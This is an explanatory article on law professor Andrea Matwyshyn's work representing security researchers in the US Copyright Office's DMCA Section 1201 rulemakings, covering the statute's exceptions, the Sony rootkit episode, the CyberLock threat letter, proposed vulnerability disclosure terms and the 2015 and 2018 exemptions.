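# Andrea Matwyshyn on legal protection for security researchers and the DMCA Section 1201 exemptions

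## How copyright law came to restrict security research

Andrea Matwyshyn is a law professor at Penn State who represented a group of academic computer scientists before the US Copyright Office in 2015. The group wanted an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 statute that forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *A Legal Overview of Section 1201* (2026), Congress passed it to encourage copyright owners to offer more of their works in digital form. But software is also a copyrighted work, and by 2015 it ran cars, insulin pumps and voting machines. People who test such products for dangerous flaws often have to bypass a lock before they can look at the code. Section 1201 restricted them even when they were doing good-faith security research, which means testing for, investigating or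 correcting security flaws to make things safer, with no plan to cause harm or infringe anyone's copyright.

### What the law forbids

Mark Stanislav, a researcher at the security firm Rapid7, held up a home web camera at a Copyright Office hearing on 26 May 2015. He had used it in his own house for quite a while before he found flaws that would let a criminal take it over and monitor its audio and video, according to the hearing transcript (U.S. Copyright Office, *Sixth Triennial 1201 Rulemaking Hearings*, 2015).

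Suppose another owner wants to check a similar camera, but the maker has encrypted its firmware, the software stored inside the device. The owner must decrypt the firmware to read its code. Copyright protects the firmware as a computer program, and the encryption is an access control, a technical measure that restricts access to a copyrighted work. Decrypting the firmware without the maker's permission is circumvention, and buying the camera does not give the owner that permission.

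Section 1201 can apply to security researchers who have not pirated anything. The statute, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, defines circumvention as descrambling, decrypting or otherwise getting around a technological measure "without the authority of the copyright owner". The definition does not require that the person then copy, sell or share the work. Infringement is a separate wrong, and Section 1201(c) preserves its defenses, including fair use. A researcher can therefore have a good defense to infringement and still face a claim for circumvention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, noted in a report on the law's side effects that violators face civil and sometimes criminal liability (EFF (2013)).

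A second ban covers tools. Nobody may make, import, offer to the public or provide a technology whose main purpose is circumvention, or which has little other commercial use, or which the seller markets for circumvention. This trafficking ban is wider than the ban on the act, since it also reaches tools for defeating copy controls, the locks that prevent copying. (The act of bypassing a pure copy control is legal in itself, though one lock often does both jobs, as on a DVD.)

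The difference matters for researchers because the exemptions that Matwyshyn's clients sought can lift only the first ban. Under Section 1201(a)(1)(E), such an exemption is not a defense against a trafficking claim, and only Congress can add exceptions to the trafficking ban. A researcher with clear permission to open the camera may therefore lack clear permission to give anyone else the program that opened it. The security firm Bishop Fox, which has an interest in the question, argues that this exposes organizations that supply researchers with testing tools to lawsuits and criminal penalties.

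### The exceptions Congress wrote in

Congress did foresee part of the problem. Section 1201 contains several permanent exceptions, and four of them come near to security research.

Section 1201(f) covers reverse engineering only for interoperability, so it does not help someone looking for bugs. It lets a lawful user of a program circumvent in order to work out how to make an independently written program run with it. Section 1201(g) covers encryption research, defined as the study of flaws in encryption applied to copyrighted works. The researcher must have obtained the copy lawfully, must need to circumvent to do the research, and must first have made a good-faith effort to get authorization. A court then considers, among other things, whether the researcher has suitable training or employment in the field, how the researcher shared the findings, and whether and when the copyright owner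 received them.

Section 1201(i) concerns privacy. It lets people circumvent a measure in order to find and disable the secret collection of personal data about their online activities, provided that this is the only effect. The computer scientists Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues emphasized this provision in *Petition for Proposed Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, filed in November 2014. They argued that Congress had already accepted that consumers may inspect code on their own machines, and that researchers should be able to act as their agents because most consumers lack the skill to do so. Matwyshyn made a related argument at the hearing, citing the aims of Representative Markey, who had proposed the provision. The argument has some force as an account of what Congress cared about, but it would fail as a reading of (i), since searching a car's braking software for flaws goes far beyond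 switching off data collection. The computer scientists appealed only to the provision's "spirit".

That leaves Section 1201(j), on security testing, which looks as if it should settle the matter. It permits access to a computer solely for good-faith testing, investigating or correcting of a security flaw, with the authorization of the computer's owner or operator. The testing must not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute. Then come two factors for deciding whether a person qualifies:

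- whether the person used the resulting information solely to promote the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared it directly with the developer;
- whether the person used or kept the information in a way that does not facilitate infringement or other violations of law, including breaches of privacy or security.

Both factors concern what happens after the test, so a lawyer advising a client beforehand cannot know how a judge will view a conference talk or what a stranger will do with a published paper. Blake Reid, who had an interest in stressing the point as counsel for another petitioner, told the U.S. Copyright Office hearing that (j) fails to give researchers "upfront certainty". He said he would argue in court that it covered his client, but would tell the same client in advance to be nervous.

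The client was Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. In 2004, as a graduate student, he and his colleagues found serious flaws in a chip used in one of the largest wireless payment systems and in car anti-theft systems. The manufacturer pressed them not to publish and raised the prospect of an expensive lawsuit under Section 1201. Lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation represented the students for free but could not guarantee that any of the exceptions would apply. The students published and the flaws were fixed, but Green now calls a lawyer at the start of every project.

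The officials were not entirely persuaded. Jacqueline Charlesworth, the Office's general counsel, pointed out that a court will always judge such conduct after the event, and wondered what "good faith" means if not another such judgment. She was right that no wording removes the problem. But an exemption that depends mainly on the researcher's purpose is easier to rely on, because researchers know their purpose at the start of a project and don't yet know where the findings will end up.

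Green went ahead despite the doubt, but others stopped. In February 2015 Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues described, in *Long Comment Regarding a Proposed Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. 1201*, how one of them had studied a secure wireless system that several government agencies used. An attorney warned that building tools to extract the firmware from one vendor's product could violate the DMCA, so the researcher kept to the published specifications and did not check for flaws in how the vendor had built the product. By 2017 the Copyright Office had itself come to favor widening the exception in Section 1201(j), and recommended that Congress do so. Matwyshyn, Bellovin and colleagues quoted the recommendation that July in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, which they submitted to the Office.

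### The triennial rulemaking

Researchers who cannot rely on a built-in exception can ask for a temporary one through a rulemaking held every three years. The early draft of Section 1201 contained a flat ban on circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2006) explains that Congress added the rulemaking as a "fail-safe" out of concern that digital locks might prevent lawful uses of copyrighted works.

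Every three years, individuals and organizations may petition for exemptions. The Copyright Office then collects three rounds of written comments (from supporters, from opponents, and in reply) and holds hearings. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, consults the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision.

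People who request an exemption bear the burden of proof. *The Triennial Rulemaking Process*, a guide from the U.S. Copyright Office, lists four things they must show: the exemption concerns at least some copyrighted works; the intended uses do not infringe; the ban harms those uses now or is likely to within three years; and the lock itself, rather than the market or some other technology, causes the harm. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Speculation, isolated harms and mere inconvenience do not count.

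The Office weighs five statutory factors when it judges harm. The first two are the availability of works for use in general and for nonprofit archiving, preservation and education. The third, which most naturally supports security researchers' case, is the ban's effect on criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. The fourth is the effect of circumvention on the market for the works. The fifth is anything else the Librarian considers appropriate, which can include matters outside copyright, such as safety.

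Every exemption expires after three years. Under the 2006 rules, supporters had to prove their whole case again to renew one. Since the seventh proceeding, which led to the 2018 exemptions, a petitioner has been able to renew an unchanged exemption with a short sworn statement if nobody offers meaningful opposition, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026).

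The evidence rule is hard to satisfy for security research because the harm consists largely of flaws that went unfound because people were afraid to look, and it is hard to prove that an undiscovered flaw exists. Petitioners do far better when a disaster has already happened, as one did in 2005.

### The Sony rootkit

In the early 2000s, record companies began to put copy-protection software on music CDs. One program, XCP, came on several million Sony BMG discs. When a customer put a disc into a Windows computer, the AutoRun feature started installing XCP. The program included a rootkit, a tool that hides files and processes from the computer's user. The rootkit hid parts of the copy protection, presumably to make them harder to remove, but it could also hide other software. Within days after the rootkit became public, malicious programs that used it to hide were spreading on the internet.

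Edward Felten, a computer science professor at Princeton, and his doctoral student J. Alex Halderman knew of problems with XCP almost a month before the public did. In a filing to the Copyright Office dated 1 December 2005, Felten and Halderman (2005) said they had delayed publication to consult lawyers about the DMCA, and that the delay had left millions of consumers at risk for weeks longer than necessary. To study such software, they would probably have to disable or remove part of it, which could count as circumvention even though they were not interested in the songs and often had no need to copy any.

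They were cautious because both had faced legal threats before. In 2000 Felten's team broke an audio watermark in response to a public challenge from a music-industry group, and then received legal threats under the DMCA. In 2003 the maker of another CD protection program threatened Halderman over an academic paper. None of these threats was carried out.

Mark Russinovich, an independent expert on Windows, broke the news. In late October 2005 he ran a routine security scan on one of his computers and found what appeared to be a rootkit, as Felten and Halderman recount in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security*. He traced it to a Sony BMG disc. Felten and Halderman then decided to accept the legal risk and finish their own work. By 15 November they had reported that Sony BMG's uninstaller was more dangerous than the rootkit because it let any web page the user visited run code on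 the machine. Sony BMG recalled the discs and promised not to bring DMCA claims against legitimate researchers. The promise was useful, but only one company made it, and only after the damage was public.

The evidence for the delay comes from the researchers themselves, who were seeking an exemption at the time, and their later account is slightly inaccurate. The February 2015 comment by Bellovin and colleagues, a group that included both men, dates the episode to 2006 and places the decision to seek an exemption before Russinovich's disclosure, but the request came about a month after it. But the central claim appears in a filing made within weeks of the events, and it is hard to see what else would have kept two specialists quiet about such a serious flaw.

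The exemption took effect on 27 November 2006. It covered sound recordings on CDs, and associated audiovisual works, whose protection measures created or exploited security flaws in personal computers. People could circumvent those measures "solely for the purpose of good faith testing, investigating, or correcting" the flaws. Felten and Halderman had also argued for allowing circumvention for ordinary listening, backups and moving music to other devices, but the final text omitted these purposes.

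The same rulemaking also changed how the Office defined exempt classes, which probably mattered more in the long run. The Office had previously defined them mainly by the kind of work involved. In 2006, while considering a request from film professors, the Register concluded that a class could also depend on who uses the work and for what purpose. This made it possible to request an exemption for software limited to good-faith security research, since an exemption for software in general would have been far too broad to win.

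The CD exemption was due to expire in October 2009, and that year Halderman asked for a broad one covering security research in general. The Register dismissed his prediction of worsening flaws as "unverifiable, contradictory, or speculative", which Reid quoted at the 2015 hearing. The exemption that followed in 2010 covered only video games. Reid complained that each exemption addressed the previous scandal. By 2015 the worrying flaws were in cars and medical devices.

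### Matwyshyn's part in the case

Matwyshyn was a corporate attorney specializing in technology transactions before she entered academia. In 2015, when she was a visiting professor at Princeton, she told the officials that she had helped companies create and protect intellectual property. By 2017 she was at Northeastern University, and she is now Professor of Law and Engineering Policy at Penn State Dickinson Law, with a second post in the university's engineering school.

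The petition of November 2014 and the comment of February 2015 list five submitters, all computer scientists: Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Edward Felten, J. Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger. Matwyshyn is not among them, and neither document identifies who drafted it, so her part in writing them is unclear. Her name appears in the comment only in a footnote citing her 2007 law review article. Her role is clearly documented from the hearing of 26 May 2015, where she said that she was representing the security researchers and also appearing as a law professor. She signed the group's written answers to the Office's follow-up questions that June, and in July 2017 she signed the petition to renew the exemption on behalf of Bellovin, Blaze and Heninger.

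The five scientists' written filings had focused on research they had never dared to begin. At the hearing, Matwyshyn shifted the emphasis somewhat, telling the officials that the issue was at root "a type of frivolous litigation", in which companies used Section 1201 to suppress discussion of flaws in their products, and she had brought a recent example.

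## The CyberLock threat and the 2015 proposal on disclosing flaws

Matwyshyn's example was a letter dated 29 April 2015, which she showed on the screen less than a month later. A lawyer at the firm Jones Day had written it to Mike Davis, a researcher at the security consultancy IOActive, on behalf of CyberLock, which makes electronic locks for financial firms and infrastructure operators. Davis had found flaws in the locks, including, as Matwyshyn understood it, a way to clone them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office transcript, she told the officials that Davis had tried repeatedly to talk to CyberLock's technical staff, and that the lawyer relied only on the DMCA.

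She had also brought a note from IOActive's general counsel, who estimated that just getting a lawsuit to discovery, the stage where the two sides exchange evidence, costs more than $250,000. A company that threatens to sue therefore doesn't need a good case, because a small consultancy or a lone researcher will usually give in long before a judge considers the merits.

Regan Smith, the Office's assistant general counsel, quoted the letter, in which CyberLock's lawyer told Davis that "you declined to share any information about your activities". Smith said she wasn't sure what had happened, but she noted that the researchers' own proposal would have required Davis to hand over much the same information. Matwyshyn answered that Davis had shared the details or had been ready to share them with the technical team. CyberLock had nobody on the panel, so the hearing never settled the point.

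Smith also wondered whether an exemption would have changed anything, since no rule can stop a company from making a baseless threat. Matwyshyn thought it would have made the threat much less likely, because a researcher could have replied in one line that the work fell within the exemption, and a lawyer would have hesitated to cite the DMCA.

### Research the petitioners gave up

In 2003 Matt Blaze, one of Matwyshyn's clients, found a similar flaw in office locks that share a master key. Somebody with an ordinary key could turn it into the master. The lock industry was unhappy and said it had known about the flaw for decades. But Blaze published without worrying about the DMCA, because the locks were purely mechanical and so had no access control to circumvent.

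In 2011 Blaze and some graduate students began to study P25, a digital two-way radio system that emergency services and federal agents use. They found weaknesses in the published protocols, along with points where manufacturers could easily have made mistakes implementing them. To check for those mistakes, the team needed to extract the firmware from radios it had bought second-hand, some on eBay. Several manufacturers ignored or rebuffed the team. After talking to lawyers, it left that part of the research "essentially untouched". P25 is probably the unnamed wireless system in the group's February 2015 comment.

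P25 is a good example of lost research but a less clear argument for the exemption, because no exemption can lift the ban on trafficking. Under Smith's questioning, Blaze agreed that this ban had been a particular problem because his team needed extraction tools. A researcher in Australia had already built some and was interested in working together, but the team felt unable to collaborate.

Bellovin and colleagues listed ten kinds of research that they had given up or delayed in the same way. The list includes hidden backdoors in consumer programs, car software, medical devices, surveillance cameras, safes and alarm systems, and the cryptographic modules that protect card payments. It also includes voting machines, although one of the group had led a study of Ohio's machines that found serious flaws in nearly every component. That study went ahead only because Ohio's Secretary of State asked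 for it. The list gives no products or dates, which makes it hard to check.

Harry Lightsey of General Motors told the officials that there was no evidence of any chilling effect on car research. But Christian Troncoso, who spoke for the software trade group BSA, thought there was "certainly" some chilling "on the edges". His statement is better evidence than the list because he was an opponent.

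### The text of the proposal

Bellovin and colleagues had proposed a first version in November 2014. Matwyshyn, Bellovin and colleagues (2015) gave the final wording in answers sent to the Office on 29 June, titled *Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures Protecting Copyrighted Works*. It applied to computer programs and databases behind access controls that might expose the public to harm from malfunctions or security flaws, and was followed by two parts joined by "or".

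Limb (a) covered circumvention to test for, investigate or correct such a flaw in good faith, whether the flaw was in the lock or in the software behind it. It placed no condition on whom the researcher told afterwards.

Limb (b) covered circumvention that formed part of research the public later got to see. It applied if the copyright holder, in practice the vendor, had failed to follow "Reasonable Vulnerability Management Practices", or if the finder sent the vendor certain details before publication or at the same time. The vendor had four duties:

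1. publish a vulnerability disclosure policy on its website;
2. display an internet "front door", meaning clear instructions for sending in reports;
3. set up an internal process, with named people who take in reports, watch public sources and talk to finders, and who have the authority to bind the company to its promises;
4. acknowledge every outside report within seven calendar days.

The finder would provide the details a vendor needed to reproduce the flaw, including a technical description, contact information, any plans to publish, an estimate of the likely impact, and the software configuration if it was not the default. For a product, the finder would add the name or model, the operating system and the version. For an online service, the finder would add the time of discovery, the web address, the browser and the input that triggered the flaw.

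Both sets of terms came from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 29147 covers how companies receive and disclose vulnerability reports, and ISO 30111 covers how they handle them internally. The first versions of the proposal simply required vendors to comply with the two standards. But ISO did not make them public, and Jacqueline Charlesworth, the Office's general counsel, said it is hard to base a law on "something no one can see". Matwyshyn agreed and said the group had spelled out the main criteria in its last round of filings for that reason.

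The proposal contained no waiting period, so a researcher could have met limb (b) by emailing the vendor the details just before presenting them at a conference. If the vendor had neglected any of its duties, the researcher did not have to notify it.

The "or" between the limbs also meant that anyone who tested in good faith satisfied limb (a) and never needed limb (b), so the disclosure terms did not bind the people they seemed to be written for. Limb (b) was useful mainly as a fallback, because a researcher whose good faith was disputed could still prove when they had sent an email. Matwyshyn made roughly this argument when she told Smith that a dispute would become a question of fact rather than legal interpretation.

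In the CyberLock case, limb (a) would have protected Davis's testing if he acted in good faith. Under limb (b), he could have published without telling CyberLock if the company lacked a disclosure policy, a front door for reports or any of the other things the limb required. If it had them all, he needed to send it the details by the day of publication, and a refusal to share them in April would not have mattered. The rule Matwyshyn described at the hearing was much stricter than the text. In her account, the vendor had a reporting channel and sound practices, and the researcher used the channel and supplied the details.

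### The front door

Charlesworth had opened the questioning on disclosure by asking whether a manufacturer should get some time to fix a product before the public learns how to hack it. Matwyshyn replied that some companies, such as Facebook, Google and Tesla, welcome reports and pay for them through bug bounties, while others have not yet "grown into" that model and respond with legal threats. A researcher can tell which kind a company is by checking whether its website offers a way to report flaws.

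Sy Damle, the deputy general counsel, accepted that anyone can see a front door, but he asked how an outsider could know whether a vendor had the internal process that the proposal also required. Matwyshyn said that the front door reassured researchers at the time, while the internal duties gave them a second line of defense if things went wrong later. For example, if a report sent through the front door got lost on a desk in the sales department and the company then threatened to sue, the researcher could point to the missing process. Damle was right that this does little for someone deciding whether to start a project, though it would still have helped a defendant.

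Steven Bellovin, another of the petitioners, added that finding out how to report a flaw is often remarkably hard, even for someone with almost 30 years in the field. Matwyshyn then read out figures from a disclosure by Nadia Heninger, a petitioner who could not be there to present them. Heninger had tried to contact 61 companies about one vulnerability:

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had some contact information available | 13 |
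| Sent a reply written by a person | 28 |
| Said they had already fixed the problem | 13 |
| Later issued a security advisory | 6 |

Three of the six advisories came only after ICS-CERT, a government team that coordinates responses to flaws in industrial systems, had prodded the vendor.

Charlesworth drew a different lesson from these numbers. She suggested that the rule could require what Heninger had done, which was to make a good-faith effort to reach every company and keep records. A researcher would use a company's contact channel if it had one and otherwise try other means. The figures support her suggestion, since only 13 companies had contact details but 28 replied, so at least 15 replies came from companies whose address Heninger had to guess. Under limb (b) Heninger would not have had to notify the 48 companies without contact information, so she took considerably more care than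 her group's proposal required.

Matwyshyn answered that most researchers already work this way and still get threats, because companies don't believe their records. Charlesworth replied that some companies will threaten people whatever the rule says. She also worried that the negotiators of the ISO standards were mostly big, sophisticated technology firms, while the law would apply to every manufacturer, including those with no staff for this work. Matwyshyn said that many different groups had taken part over eight years. She suggested that companies could name a contact for security reports, as they already do for copyright complaints, but Charlesworth pointed out that Congress had written the copyright requirement into the statute.

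Much of the trouble came from small vendors. Mark Stanislav, the Rapid7 researcher, had also found flaws in an internet-connected toy pig that plays voice messages to children. The maker had no channel for reporting flaws, so he went through its help desk and spent days persuading the staff that the problem was real. After about six weeks, his employer prepared to publish the findings. A reporter then called the company, which claimed it had never heard from any researcher. Its chief executive replied to Stanislav the same day, on an email thread they already shared.

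More companies now have a front door for vulnerability reports than in 2015, but plenty still lack one. The IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026), the latest in an eight-year series on connected devices, reports better disclosure practice among well-known brands and uneven progress elsewhere. Several UK retailers reached full compliance on the products sampled, which the foundation credits to clear domestic regulation. Consumer Reports' *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* names two makers of connected locks, Lockly and Level, among the companies that lag behind.

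### How long a vendor should have

The opponents cared most about timing. Troncoso said BSA could accept an exemption if researchers had to tell the developer first and leave enough time for a fix. He argued that publishing a flaw at the same time as reporting it lets criminals attack products before they are patched. When Charlesworth asked how much time was enough, Troncoso could not say, because some patches are easy and others need long testing. He also thought BSA's members would be uncomfortable with a fixed deadline.

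That describes software engineering reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for a legal rule because, without a deadline, a vendor that never finishes its patch can delay publication forever. Lightsey complained more bluntly that the exemption would limit carmakers' ability "to control that research".

The researchers did not dispute that vendors should usually hear about flaws first. Matthew Green, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer, said he always tries to tell them, but he thought no single written rule could cover every case. When a flaw affects hundreds of companies, telling all of them almost guarantees a leak. He said that too many people knew about Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, and that the news came out two weeks early, before Google, Yahoo and others had patched their systems.

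Bellovin had twice kept serious flaws secret in the 1990s. Both times, nobody felt any urgency to fix a secret problem, and attackers exploited the flaw before a fix was available. Blaze described a 2007 study of voting machines in which his team gave its results to the vendors, the state authorities and the public at the same time. Election officials could change their procedures immediately, while the vendors could not have repaired the machines before the next election.

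Charlesworth then suggested a compromise in which researchers would warn the public but leave out the instructions. Blaze said that he does this when he can, but some warnings can't be given without revealing how to exploit the flaw. For example, if a car's brakes failed whenever the driver signaled left three times, owners could check their cars only by learning the attack. Stanislav had a more practical reason to publish details, because a camera company's technology chief had publicly called his findings inaccurate and the details proved them correct.

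Blake Reid, Green's counsel, drew the broadest conclusion, that the Office should not prescribe how disclosure happens. He said that decisions about disclosure had long belonged to security researchers and had become a copyright matter only because a digital lock was involved. Matwyshyn's proposal, by contrast, did prescribe how disclosure happens, though only lightly. Charlesworth responded to Reid that if the right course depends so much on the case, perhaps Congress was wise to make disclosure just one factor for a court to weigh in Section 1201(j). Reid replied by turning to the First Amendment.

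Matwyshyn had a better reply on timing. She said researchers who fear a lawsuit delay contacting the vendor so that it has less time to sue before they publish. Without that fear, they would contact vendors sooner, which is what BSA said it wanted. Her suggestion that some researchers might sell a flaw rather than risk reporting it was weaker. Charlesworth found the argument disturbing and asked for evidence. Bellovin cited one well-known researcher who had sold a flaw to a US government agency, but he didn't know whether legal risk was a factor.

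### The First Amendment argument

After the hearing, the Office asked for more information on disclosure and the First Amendment. Matwyshyn and colleagues replied in June with a letter that draws on "Hacking Speech", her 2013 article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*. They give the example of a vendor that sues an academic over a conference paper describing a serious flaw and naming the product. They predict that some courts would treat the paper as plainly protected speech. More cautious courts might see it as "informational" speech that criminals could misuse, and ask whether that danger justifies punishing the author.

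Those courts would turn to *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under the O'Brien test, when an act combines speech with conduct, the government may regulate the conduct if its interest is important enough and it restricts speech no more than necessary. Matwyshyn therefore considers the speaker's intent crucial, and she argues that courts can assess it in several steps. They first ask what the researcher meant to achieve. They then consider whether the work adds to knowledge and where it was presented, since an academic journal or a reputable conference suggests a wish to inform. Finally, they look for mitigation, such as warning the author of the flawed code or withholding details that only an attacker would need.

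Two earlier cases mark the ends of her scale. In *Rice v. Paladin*, the publisher of a murder manual lost after conceding criminal intent. In *Herceg v. Hustler*, a magazine won although it had printed information about a deadly practice. The letter attributes that win to the magazine's precautions. A researcher who presents at a conference and leaves out the dangerous details is much closer to the magazine in *Hustler*.

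This is persuasive about the paper but less so about Section 1201, because the ban on circumvention applies to what the researcher did in the lab before writing the paper. A vendor could say it is suing over the decryption, not the speech. O'Brien lost on similar reasoning when the Court held that the government could punish him for burning his draft card, whatever message he meant to send.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has since reasoned similarly in *Green v. Department of Justice*. Green and Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, sued in 2016. Green wanted to publish a book on security research containing code that could bypass locks, and Huang wanted to distribute a device and code for decrypting digital video. In 2022 the court upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction. The government had conceded that Green's book would not violate the statute, so he faced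 no credible threat of prosecution. Huang lost because, in the court's view, Section 1201 applies to code because of what it does to a lock, not because of any idea it expresses. The law therefore only had to pass intermediate scrutiny, a test much like O'Brien's, and the court thought it probably did. In 2024 the court rejected the claims that Section 1201 is invalid on its face, either because it restricts too much speech or because the triennial rulemaking amounts to a licensing system for speech.

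The government's concession about the book fits Matwyshyn's prediction that scholarly publication is safe. The ruling against Huang goes against her further argument that applying the statute to a researcher would punish the content of speech. Neither decision dealt with her hypothetical case of a vendor suing over a conference paper, and the government's concession would not stop such a vendor. After the hearing, the Center for Democracy and Technology and New America's Open Technology Institute (CDT and OTI, 2015) reminded the Office that Section 1203 lets anyone injured by a violation sue. The CyberLock threat also came from the company's lawyer rather than a prosecutor.

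## What the Copyright Office granted and how the exemption changed

The researchers won an exemption in October 2015, but it would probably not have helped Mike Davis, whose case Matwyshyn had brought to the hearing. The exemption covered consumer products, vehicles and implanted medical devices, and neither CyberLock's commercial locks nor Blaze's P25 radios were consumer products.

### The 2015 rule

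Maria Pallante, the Register of Copyrights, considered overlapping requests for software in general, cars and medical devices together in her recommendation of 8 October 2015, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015). She sided with the researchers on most of the copyright questions. She concluded that copying a program to test it is likely to be fair use, since the copy does not compete with the original. If publishing a flaw hurts a product's sales, the harm comes from criticism, and copyright does not protect against that.

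Pallante also found substantial evidence that the ban discouraged universities and government bodies from funding outside research, even though the opponents had shown that manufacturers authorize a good deal of it. She noted that a manufacturer who cooperates may have reasons to delay or prevent publication.

Public safety concerns counted against the researchers. The Office had told three federal agencies about the proceeding, and all had reservations. The Environmental Protection Agency opposed the exemption for cars because it thought the ban helped prevent tampering with emissions controls. The Department of Transportation worried that researchers might not appreciate the safety consequences of their work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted the rule to distinguish a device on a test bench from one in a patient. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration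 (NTIA), which the Register must consult, favored an exemption for all computer programs and said these safety concerns had "at best a very tenuous nexus to copyright protection". Pallante agreed but still gave the concerns weight.

The final rule, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2015), was much narrower than the text Matwyshyn's group had requested in June:

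| | Request, June 2015 | Rule, October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Computer programs and databases | Computer programs |
| Devices | Any | Devices designed mainly for individual consumers; voting machines; motorized land vehicles; implanted medical devices and their personal monitors, if no patient uses or will use them |
| Acquisition | No condition | Lawful |
| Purpose | Good-faith testing, investigating or correcting of flaws | The same, but "solely" |
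| Setting | No condition | A controlled environment designed to avoid harm to people |
| Other laws | No condition | No violation of any applicable law, including the CFAA |
| Findings | No condition under limb (a); under limb (b), details to the vendor unless it had neglected its duties | Used primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or its users, and not in a way that facilitates infringement |
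| Start | No delay | Voting machines at once, everything else after 12 months |

Pallante limited which devices the exemption covered because most of the evidence was about consumer products. The original petition had mentioned nuclear power plants and air traffic control, but the researchers had not explained how the ban was holding back work on such systems, or why the owners could not authorize it. She applied the evidence rule fairly, although Blaze's account of the P25 radios was a detailed example from outside the consumer market. Oddly, the limit also meant that if the same program ran on a home device and an industrial one, a researcher could test it only on the home device.

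The condition on the research setting caused less argument. News reports had suggested that a researcher had tampered with an airliner in flight, and the researchers at the hearing all agreed that nobody should test live systems.

The delay was intended to give other agencies time to prepare, but it left most of the exemption in effect for only two of its three years. Pallante did not apply the delay to voting machines because nobody had raised a safety concern about them and a presidential election was coming.

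### What became of the disclosure terms

The exemption included none of the disclosure terms that Matwyshyn's group had drafted, but the opponents had not won either. They wanted researchers to notify the vendor first, but did not want the Office to endorse particular practices and preferred the open-ended factors in Section 1201(j).

Pallante said she favored responsible disclosure. But she thought the subject was too divisive to settle in a copyright proceeding and that a firm disclosure requirement might raise First Amendment problems. General Motors, the only opponent to address the free-speech point, agreed that any disclosure standard could raise such problems. "In this arena, copyright law does not provide an answer," Pallante wrote. She therefore borrowed what she took to be the basic idea of Section 1201(j) and required only that researchers use their findings primarily to promote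 security or safety.

That spared researchers the waiting period BSA had wanted. It also brought back some of the uncertainty Blake Reid had complained about, because the condition concerns what happens after the test. Pallante added in her recommendation that "irresponsible disclosure" would take research outside the exemption. She did not define the phrase, and it does not appear in the rule. A vendor could argue that a researcher who published without warning had not used the findings primarily to promote security. Matwyshyn's limb (b) would have given the researcher a clearer answer.

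### Matwyshyn's warning about the CFAA

Matwyshyn had specifically warned against the condition on other laws. The CFAA punishes people who access a computer without authorization or who exceed their authorized access. In 2015 the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether someone could violate the CFAA just by breaching a contract, such as a website's terms of service. In their letter of June 2015, Matwyshyn and colleagues counted three such disagreements over the CFAA. They argued that making the exemption conditional on the CFAA would bring this uncertainty into Section 1201 and embolden companies that wanted to silence researchers.

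Suppose a home camera works only through its maker's server, and the terms of service forbid security testing. In a part of the country where breaching those terms could violate the CFAA, the maker could argue that a researcher who bypassed the camera's lock while it was connected had lost the exemption. The maker could then sue under Section 1201 as well, and its terms of service would in effect limit the exemption.

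To avoid this, NTIA had suggested simply stating that the exemption did not remove the need to comply with other laws. Researchers who broke another law would then have been liable for that violation but kept their protection under Section 1201. Pallante instead followed Section 1201(j), which contains the stricter condition, and cited the agencies' worry that an exemption might undermine their own rules. Neither reason addresses the split over contracts. Matwyshyn had the stronger argument, because the CFAA would have applied to researchers whether or not the exemption mentioned it.

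### Renewal in 2017 and revision in 2018

The original petitioners divided the work when the exemption came up for renewal. On 31 July 2017, Matwyshyn and colleagues asked the Office to renew it unchanged, on behalf of Bellovin, Blaze and Heninger. Felten and Halderman also asked for renewal, but in September they filed a second petition to remove the exemption's limits. This does not necessarily mean that the group disagreed, since petitioners could not use the renewal form to request changes.

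Matwyshyn declared under penalty of perjury that the exemption had "materially improved" researchers' ability to do and publish their work. Her main example was the DEF CON security conference, which had bought electronic voting machines that month and let several thousand people examine them. Some participants found ways to manipulate the machines that could affect an election. She also said Consumer Reports had begun to test the code in consumer products. These claims come from people who wanted the exemption renewed, and some of the testing might have happened without it. But DEF CON was a public event with a known date, which makes it better evidence than the list of abandoned projects from 2015.

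Felten and Halderman, now with Reid as their counsel, objected to five features of the rule. They wanted to drop the list of devices because nobody could be sure what counted as a consumer device, and because it left out products such as building automation systems and commercial networking equipment. They said the Office had never explained what made an environment "controlled", and that some flaws show up only in real conditions. They also argued that the condition on other laws exposed researchers to double liability, that the word "solely" might rule out teaching and scholarship, and that the condition on the use of findings restricted speech and might prevent researchers from telling people to stop using a hopelessly insecure product.

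That last example is weak, because the rule expressly allowed findings that protect "those who use such devices". The complaint about the devices was much stronger, and it succeeded. According to the Federal Register (2018), the government's official journal, the new record contained many more examples of research that the list had prevented. The Acting Register therefore made three changes:

- She removed the list of devices, so the exemption now covered programs on any lawfully acquired device.
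- She added computers and networks that a researcher cannot acquire, such as a building's control system, provided that the owner or operator authorizes the work.
- She deleted the word "controlled", leaving "an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".

This probably brought Blaze's second-hand radios within the exemption, though not his extraction tools.

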